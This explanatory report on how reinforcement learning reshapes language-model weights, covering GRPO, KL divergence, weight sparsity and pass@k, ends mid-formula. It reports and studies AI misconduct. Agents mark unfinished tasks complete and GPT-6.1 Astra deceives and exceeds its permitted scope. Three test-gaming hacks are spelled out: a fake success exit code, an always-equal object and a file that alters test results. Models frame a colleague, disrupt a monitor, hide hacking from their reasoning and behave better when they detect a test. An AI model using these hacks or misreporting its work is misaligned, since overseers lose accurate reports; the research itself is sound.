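# Reinforcement learning's changes to model weights, and whether its accuracy gains can be kept without its side effects

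## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, and rely on it heavily to improve mathematics, programming and other work whose answers a machine can check. The gains in accuracy can be very large, but they often come with unintended habits, such as unreadable reasoning, narrower answers or the gaming of tests. Developers would like to keep the accuracy and remove these habits.

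*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone. During training, its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single answer. It also remained limited at writing and open-ended questions because the training covered only reasoning tasks.

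OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion outside it. Because the reward was for a style and not for correct answers, the episode doesn't show whether accuracy gains bring side effects, but it is good evidence that a habit can spread well beyond the conditions in which training rewarded it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues warn of a more serious possibility, misalignment that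 arises through deception or through reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task.

### The model before and after

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one token according to those probabilities. Training changes the weights, which changes the probabilities.

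The starting checkpoint is the model just before reinforcement learning, with weights W0. Its earlier training varies. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model trained only to predict text, whereas *Tulu 3* (2024), on an open family of models, describes reinforcement learning that follows preference fine-tuning, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. This difference matters when diagnosing side effects, because a habit already present at W0 is not a side effect of reinforcement learning.

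Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual alternative to reinforcement learning, trains a model to reproduce given example texts, token by token. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, explains that the samples for SFT come from a fixed dataset or a separate teacher model, while in reinforcement learning the model generates them itself. Each complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and it normally includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. A reward for results does not inherently tie the model to human ways of writing, as imitating human-written examples does.

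In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* introduced, a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct. The program replaces the reward model used in earlier methods, a neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the program compared mathematical results with known solutions or ran code against test cases. A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that placed the reasoning between designated tags, and neither reward depended on whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

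### One training step

The standard algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs an additional network about the size of the model to estimate the expected reward for a question. GRPO instead estimates it from the rewards for the model's other answers to the same question.

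A step begins with sampling. For each question the model writes a group of G rollouts, and DeepSeek-AI set G at 16. The checking program then gives each rollout i a reward r_i, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. From each reward the algorithm subtracts the mean of the group, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This yields the rollout's advantage:

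A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the training signal. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard.

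Finally, the algorithm changes the weights to raise the probability of every token in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lower the probability of every token in the others. A clipping rule limits each step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. The model then generates new rollouts and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 such steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in all.

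The algorithm assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout. If a correct solution contains the decisive calculation, a needless repetition and a stray foreign word, it applies the same positive number to all three. Over many rollouts some of this evens out, because a useless token that appears equally often in right and wrong answers has its probability raised about as much as lowered. But a pattern that happened to accompany success becomes more likely overall. The online essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that chains of thought will therefore often contain passages that correlated with reward during training but serve no purpose for the model.

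Reinforcement learning can make a small model's output look odd. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a student research project, trained a model of 1.5 billion weights with GRPO on school arithmetic. In several runs, accuracy held steady or rose while the answers filled up with meaningless tokens. Asked how many weeks of babysitting would pay for a phone, one model subtracted $240 from $800, divided by $80 and correctly answered seven weeks, but between the steps it wrote fragments of program code and text in half a dozen writing systems. The researchers judged that the gibberish did not contribute to the answer, because the necessary reasoning was still there in plain English. However, their conditions were unusual. They sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and in the arithmetic runs they also added a bonus for variety.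 With a lower temperature or no bonus, those runs showed little or no gibberish.

### Weight update and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning ends with a second set of weights, W_RL. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives the weight update:

ΔW = W_RL − W0

Subtracting a model's weights before reinforcement learning from its weights afterward gives one number for every weight. These differences contain everything that training changed, useful or not, and anyone who has both models can easily compute them.

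KL divergence measures change in the output instead. It expresses how far one model's output probabilities are from another's:

KL(P‖Q) = average of [log P(y) − log Q(y)] over texts y drawn from P

If only two words are possible at some point in a sentence, and the starting checkpoint gives each of them 50% while the RL-trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.37. Computed in the other direction it is 0.51, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't track the size of ΔW, because a large change in weights that barely affect the output leaves KL almost unchanged. KL is still very useful in practice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the newly trained task, determines how much of its earlier ability a model forgets.

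The original form of GRPO subtracts a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, from the objective to keep the model near a reference model. This constraint is often weak or absent. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not directly limit the total distance from the starting checkpoint. Many implementations set β to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), and Lambert lists recent recipes with no KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

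Where the penalty does apply, theory gives an exact account of what the reward requires. The best possible model under the penalised objective, in the derivation that Lambert presents, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Consider two correct answers to the same question, one in clear English and one full of stray symbols. They earn the same reward, so the exponential factor is the same for both, and the ideal model produces them in the same proportion as the reference did. A shift towards the messy answer would be a sign of weight drift, movement of the weights that the rise in reward did not require. A habit can nevertheless grow without any drift, if answers that display it are right more often. Real training also falls short of this ideal, since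 every answer depends on the same weights and raising one answer's probability disturbs the others.

### The hypothesis in four claims

If some of the movement was unnecessary, perhaps a developer can undo it. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) come close to stating this idea in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*. They made dozens of updates on one fixed batch of rollouts, far more than is customary, and used the resulting model as a teacher to train a student, which was a fresh copy of the original model. The training signal was the teacher's probability for each token, relative to the original model's, on rollouts that the original model had written. They also limited each update to keep the student close to the original. The student reached comparable or better accuracy with much less KL divergence, and they concluded that much of the teacher's divergence was "unnecessary drift".

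For a developer who wants to repair a finished model, the hypothesis comes to four claims:

1. Reinforcement learning moves many weights.
2. Part of that movement serves accuracy, and part of it causes side effects.
3. A developer can pull the two parts apart.
4. Retraining on filtered outputs does so.

*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, an informal overview, challenges the claim that many weights move, citing work in which RLVR left about 80% of a model's weights unchanged. The changes also do not divide cleanly into useful learning and harmful drift, since drift may be harmless and the goblins came from changes that a reward directly favoured.

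Removing a side effect of reinforcement learning could also remove the accuracy gain, because the same change in the weights may produce both. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, reports a direction in the space of weights along which reward and answer length rose together. A developer who wanted shorter answers could not move the weights back along that direction and expect to keep the higher reward.

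In filtered retraining, the developer samples outputs from the RL-trained model, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes a model on the rest. If that model is the checkpoint from before RL, it never receives the RL weight update, ΔW. It learns a new update from the good outputs alone, so nobody has to find out which changes in ΔW did the harm. The method might therefore work even if ΔW can't be separated into helpful and harmful parts, provided that the good outputs are enough to teach the accuracy.

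A habit can then reach the new model only through the text, but it can still get through. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which model-written rollouts carry a verbal tic into later training. Retraining may also introduce side effects that the RL-trained model did not have. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT can end arbitrarily far from the base model, while reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to it.

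### Two yardsticks for a repair

A repair has to meet two demands at once, and a single score would hide a failure in one of them. The first yardstick is the share of gain kept:

share of gain kept = (accuracy after the repair − starting accuracy) / (RL-trained accuracy − starting accuracy)

Its counterpart applies the same arithmetic to a bad habit, where "rate" means how often the habit occurs:

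share of side effect left = (rate after the repair − starting rate) / (RL-trained rate − starting rate)

This report scores a repair by the percentage of the accuracy gain it keeps and the percentage of the side effect that remains. These are working definitions, not established metrics. A perfect repair scores 100% on the gain and 0% on the side effect. Leaving the model unchanged scores 100% on both, and going back to the starting checkpoint scores 0% on both. A repair that scores 50% on both is therefore no more selective than undoing half of the training. Each side effect needs its own score, because a method that restores readable reasoning may leave reward hacking unchanged.

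In the first round of one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the original model averaged 67.9 on three sets of competition problems, the teacher 73.8 and the student 71.1. The student kept 3.2 of the teacher's 5.9-point gain, or 54%, at a KL divergence of 0.010, compared with the teacher's 0.041. They had deliberately stopped the student early, after ten steps. In another comparison, over five sets of problems, the original model scored 68.5, the teacher 72.9 and the student 73.3, so the student kept 109% of the gain. The share of side effects left can't be calculated in either case, because KL divergence doesn't measure habits. A model can move far from its starting checkpoint and still write clearly, or move very little and pick up a habit such as saying "goblin".

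Both shares become unreliable when reinforcement learning changed little. One teacher in the same work improved on the original model by only half a point, from 68.5 to 69.0, and its student scored 69.2. By the formula, that student kept 140% of the gain, though its average was only 0.2 points above the teacher's.

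## Recording the accuracy gains and the bad habits

Before trying any repair, a developer should run the same tests on the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model, with the same prompts, sampling temperature, length limit and grading rules. The developer needs both sets of results to calculate what share of the accuracy gain a repair keeps and what share of the side effects remains.

Grading rules can distort the measured accuracy gain. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems whose answers belong in a box. When they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the starting checkpoint's scores rose on every benchmark, so some answers previously marked wrong were correct but in the wrong place. Under stricter grading, part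 of the gain therefore comes from learning how to present an answer. A repair could probably recover that part with very little training, which would make it appear to keep more reasoning ability than it did.

The starting checkpoint's habits need recording too, so that nobody blames reinforcement learning for them. For example, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, was about as common in models with no reinforcement learning as in models with various amounts of it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, although some forms then increased, in one case from roughly 20% to 30%. Only that increase of about ten points would count as a side effect, so a repair would only need to bring the rate back to roughly 20%.

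A starting checkpoint can also inherit a habit that reinforcement learning gave an older model. Text written by ChatGPT has been common in training data since about the end of 2023, so a model that has only learned to predict text may already imitate a flattering assistant.

### Strange reasoning text

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the best-known source of odd chains of thought. Ordinary English words such as "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow" turn up in its reasoning where they make no apparent sense, sometimes in strings like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that "overshadow" occurred up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in web text. o3 used the odd words more often on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than in tests for scheming.

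Excerpts that the evaluation organisation METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also contain "marinade" and "illusions", but excerpts don't show how often such words occur. Apollo found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, and they were more frequent where the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops. This count is objective and easy to make, but it misses switches into languages written in Latin script, such as French or Spanish. It also compares only finished models, so it doesn't give the rate before reinforcement learning.

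Scores for overall legibility are harder to trust. Arun Jose scored the reasoning of several open models on a scale where higher numbers mean less legible text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got 4.59, DeepSeek-R1 got 4.30 and the Qwen team's QwQ got 3.78. DeepSeek had trained R1 to be more readable than R1-Zero, but their scores are close. Some regular users of R1 dispute its score and describe its reasoning as plain English. A developer who relies on automatic scores should also have people read a random sample from both models. Meta's paper on its Code World Model, a model for programming, gives some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish outside OpenAI's models too.

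The choice of checkpoints to compare also affects which training stage a developer blames for a bad habit. One of the researchers who studied o3 at different stages attributes most of the repeated words to safety training, which came after the main reinforcement learning and used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. Earlier transcripts had much less repetition, but words had already drifted from their usual meanings. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would attribute both habits to reinforcement learning.

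### Overselling and careless work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools, and then reports what it did. It oversells when it claims to have achieved more than it did. The natural measure of overselling is the share of tasks that the agent reports as finished but an independent check finds unfinished.

Much of the public evidence is anecdotal. One reader, commenting on a blog post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI agents in a public experiment called AI Village that "solved" a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed. Another commenter had seen similar problems with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and asked how to tell whether a model is misrepresenting its work or can't assess it. A developer can partly separate the two by showing the same model its log in a fresh session and asking whether it finished the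 task. If the model notices the missing work, it was capable of reporting it.

A more serious case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Internal tests had found that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

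Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done. However, it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Tests should therefore measure both, because a fix that made the model give up early would reduce unauthorised actions but lose some of the improvement in task completion.

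GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour is not yet confirmed as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The model was compared with a predecessor, not with its own starting checkpoint, and the press reports give no rates. OpenAI still had to find the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The plan suggests OpenAI expects further training to correct the problem, but it does not show that the correction would preserve the improvement.

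### Reward hacking and its spread

Reward hacking is easier to count, because a developer can plant known flaws in a test and record how often the model exploits them. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, where they tried to reproduce Anthropic's work using open models. Their programming problems allowed three hacks. A program could exit early with a code that signals success, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or add a file that alters the test results. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and putting the reasoning in the right format earned 1.

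They trained two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to hack under most of the KL penalties tried. In another, the prompt didn't describe the hacks, but the models had first learned about them from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers. Only the two Olmo models learned to hack during training in that setting.

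The institute also tested whether hacking led to misbehaviour on unrelated tasks, which is known as emergent misalignment. Its six tests included one where the model could frame a colleague and another where it could disrupt a monitoring system. The prompted runs in this table had no KL penalty and are among those with the worst misbehaviour. For the runs with documents, the table gives both repetitions of each model that learned to hack.

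| How the model knew of the hacks | Model | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
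| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

An average hides most of these differences. The first Olmo 7B run framed a colleague in 65% of cases but rarely disrupted the monitor, while GPT-OSS-20B did nearly the reverse. The two Olmo 7B runs differed by 26 percentage points on the same test, so a developer who trains only once could easily mistake chance for an effect. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the models hacked consistently, but that the hacking did not consistently spread to other misbehavior. When they combined the documents with the prompt by mistake, all the models learned to hack, but GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned on average.

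Their control runs, which repeated the reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled, are a useful model for recording side effects because they separate the effect of learning to hack from that of reinforcement learning in general. In the document setting, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the first Olmo 7B run, because its control had also drifted towards misalignment. The documents had already made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so a developer who compared the final versions of those two models with the originals would wrongly attribute that misalignment to reinforcement learning.

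Strange reasoning can also inflate a model's measured rate of misalignment. The original graders had sometimes marked gibberish or simple confusion as misaligned, so the institute replaced them with a stricter one that looked for clear harmful intent. A developer who looks only at the chain of thought may undercount hacking, and the code and the test log are better evidence, since Olmo 32B hacked in some runs without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

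A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In a reward-hacking Olmo 32B model, prompts that mentioned evaluation reduced misbehaviour more than prompts that asked it to behave well. The researchers tested only two models with small samples and were not confident in the effect, but the result is a reason to vary the prompts rather than rely on one that mentions a test.

### Loss of variety

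Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. This may do little harm when the model settles on a correct answer, but it is harmful when the model settles on a wrong answer to a problem it used to solve occasionally. Before this training, a user with an automatic checker could have sampled many attempts and kept the right one.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Running only k attempts on each problem gives a noisy result, so evaluators generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones and calculate

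pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. (If fewer than k attempts are wrong, the second number is zero.) Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.49. On average that shortcut is too low.

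Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Take a test with only two problems. The starting checkpoint solves problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.05, while the RL-trained model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B:

| | Solves A | Solves B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.90 |
| RL-trained model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

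With 32 attempts, the starting checkpoint almost certainly solves A and has an 81% chance of solving B. The RL-trained model still solves only half of the test. It scores higher than the starting checkpoint with up to four attempts and lower with five or more. The share of side effect left can also be calculated here, using pass@32 in place of a rate. A repaired model with a pass@32 of 0.80 would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.40 that training lost, leaving 25% of the side effect.

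Training can make a model stop solving problem B without ever penalising a correct solution to it. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answer 66.3% of the time when the success probability is 0.05. The model learns nothing about B from such a group, but updates from other problems still change the same weights and concentrate probability on answers that were already likely. The correct solution to B may become too rare to sample before training has reinforced it often enough. Larger groups help, but even with the 16 rollouts that DeepSeek-AI used, 44% of groups would contain no correct answer.

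Zhou's account predicts that losses will concentrate on problems that the starting checkpoint solves in under 10% of attempts but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256. A study of 3,000 problems with Qwen2.5-7B was consistent with this. The theory deliberately simplifies by dividing all solutions into one correct and one incorrect family, and it doesn't prove that GRPO must cause these losses.

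### The dispute over pass@k

The argument over what reinforcement learning adds began in earnest with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting checkpoints generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training, with these results in percent on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and the easier MATH500:

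| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 steps produced 82% of the eventual gain in accuracy but only 15% of the eventual loss in pass@256. The overtraining experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed a similar pattern. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In these runs, at least, most of the accuracy gain did not depend on the later loss of variety.

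Yue and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably and does not teach it new ones. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the starting checkpoint solved 23 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The programming results fit this conclusion less well. On part of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the RL-trained model solved 20 problems, including one that the starting checkpoint had not.

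A weak model with hundreds of attempts could guess a numerical answer, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. The starting checkpoint had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result on GSM8K. The researchers also raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the starting checkpoint's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting checkpoint's, so a developer can't expect to recover the lost problems just by sampling more randomly.

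*ProRL* (2025) argued in response that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to solve. This result and the finding of a loss that grows during training can both be right if the recipe and the tasks differ. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a consensus that the outcome depends on how close the starting checkpoint is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning mainly makes success more frequent on tasks the checkpoint can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the checkpoint's ability.

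The overtraining experiments give more direct evidence for expansion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked the problems that their starting checkpoint had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but more problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the average fell. A falling pass@256 therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Failing all 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing 256 in a row. A developer should therefore record which problems each model solved, and repeat the sampling before calling a problem lost or gained.

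The net loss is not universal either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. OLMo-2-1B is a small model, and GSM8K is an easy test on which it had few rare solutions to lose. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on three mathematics benchmarks and found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of only 0.5 percentage points.

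Cai and colleagues also raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting checkpoints, by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher model between rounds of reinforcement learning. Their result shows that training that includes RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It doesn't show whether RLVR can do so alone, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the model had not found. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored above its starting checkpoint throughout the pass@k curve.

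Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can enable a model to solve long problems by making the individual steps more reliable. Suppose a solution needs 30 independent steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem about twice in 100,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.6%. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 4% of attempts and its pass@256 is almost 100%. The starting checkpoint could already do every step, but the model can solve the whole problem in a realistic number of attempts only after the steps become more reliable.

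## Measuring how the weights moved

The hypothesis starts from the claim that reinforcement learning moves many weights. This could mean that training alters a large share of the individual weights, acts along many independent directions, disturbs the parts of W0 that matter most, or greatly changes the model's output. These effects need not occur together.

### Four measurements

The simplest measurement is the share of weights changed, which is the number of nonzero entries in ΔW divided by the number of weights. Researchers often report the share left unchanged instead, which they call update sparsity. Both figures treat a tiny change the same as a large one.

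Rank measures the number of independent directions in a change. Most weights sit in matrices, and singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each component takes the part of the input along the direction v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i and outputs the result along the direction u_i. The components are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. Like the simple count, rank counts a negligible component the same as a dominant one.

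A change can be small by one measurement and large by the other. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, changing only the numbers on the diagonal alters 0.1% of the weights, but the change has the maximum rank, 1,000. Adding 0.001 to every number alters all the weights, but that change has a rank of 1.

A researcher can also decompose W0 and compare the changes with its strongest singular directions, known as the principal directions. This shows whether training disturbed the main structure of the original model, but not whether the disturbance helped or hurt, because nobody has labelled the directions by what they do.

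KL divergence, unlike the other three measures, requires running both models on a chosen set of prompts. Because it compares outputs, it most closely reflects behaviour. However, the result depends on the prompts, and it can't show which weights caused a shift or whether anyone would object to the change.

### A minority of weights in nearly every matrix

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten pairs of public checkpoints from before and after training and concluded that reinforcement learning changes roughly 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%. Six of the pairs came from methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences. In the other four, the model generated its own rollouts during training, as in GRPO, and the share of weights that changed ranged from 14%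 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to 31.5% for an earlier DeepSeek mathematics model.

Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and only the layer normalisation weights, which rescale signals between layers, stayed almost fixed. A developer therefore can't undo the training by restoring a few layers. In four models that the researchers checked for rank, the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

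Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights had played any part. They noted which weights differed at the end of a run, went back to the start, and repeated the training with all other weights frozen. They tried this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and with PRIME, which rewards intermediate reasoning steps as well as the final answer. The restricted PRIME run scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the full run. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3% for the full run.

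The restricted runs also ended at almost the same weights as the full runs. For DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched to within 0.00001, and for PRIME, 90.5% did. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but this is a weak test because training may have changed many weights by less than that.

The accuracy gain evidently did not require changing the frozen weights. But the second run trained every weight that had visibly changed in the first, whether the change was useful, harmful or neither. A model that ends at nearly the same weights should also behave in nearly the same way, so this subnetwork does not isolate the useful part of ΔW.

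ΔW, the difference between the two checkpoints, also misses weights that moved and came back. In a PRIME run, about 20% of the weights ended with different values, and about another 8% received updates that cancelled out.

Different runs tend to change many of the same weights. In two runs that differed only in random seed, about 60% of the weights altered in one were also altered in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Of the weights altered in a DPO run, 59% also changed in a PRIME run that used different data, compared with 23% expected by chance. If runs on different data overlap this much, a developer can't reliably infer a weight's function from its location.

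Supervised training can also produce sparse updates. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar text, by contrast, changed more than 90% of the weights. The researchers think sparsity comes mainly from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Removing the KL penalty and the limit on gradient size made little difference.

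### What the number format hides

Rounding accounts for part of this sparsity. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. A weight near 0.05 lies between 2^−5 (0.03125) and 2^−4 (0.0625), where the gap is

2^−5 / 128 = 2^−12 ≈ 0.00024

If training changes this weight by 0.000001, the result rounds back to the old value and the change disappears from the saved checkpoint.

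Changes this small are normal in reinforcement learning, where a single step often moves a weight by about a millionth. Training software usually keeps a more precise working copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up. A weight that starts exactly on a bfloat16 value near 0.05 would need about 123 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction before its saved value changed. Near 0.001, where the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values is about 0.0000076, four steps would be enough.

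Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise number format. The models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. Measured sparsity also depends on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, which left 81% of the weights in one model "unchanged". With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the figure was 52%.

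*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the tolerance problem by checking whether the stored bfloat16 values were identical before and after training. By this test, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, depending on the model, and supervised fine-tuning changed between 81% and 99%. The figure was 62% for ProRL, the model used to argue that longer training can expand what a model is able to solve. So the common claim that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged is true of many models but not all.

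When a developer runs the finished model in bfloat16, changes that rounding erased have no effect on its answers. The saved ΔW is therefore still the right thing to repair, even though it is a poor record of how much training pushed on each weight.

### Why the changes avoid the strongest directions

Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the changed weights form regular bands in the matrices, and the bands recur from run to run. Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three successive "gates".

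The first gate limits the size of each step. The model learns from rollouts that it has just written, so one update can only shift probability among answers that it already gives. Clipping keeps the shift small even without a KL penalty. If the KL divergence of one step is at most K, then the length of the step in weight space is at most about

√(2K/μ)

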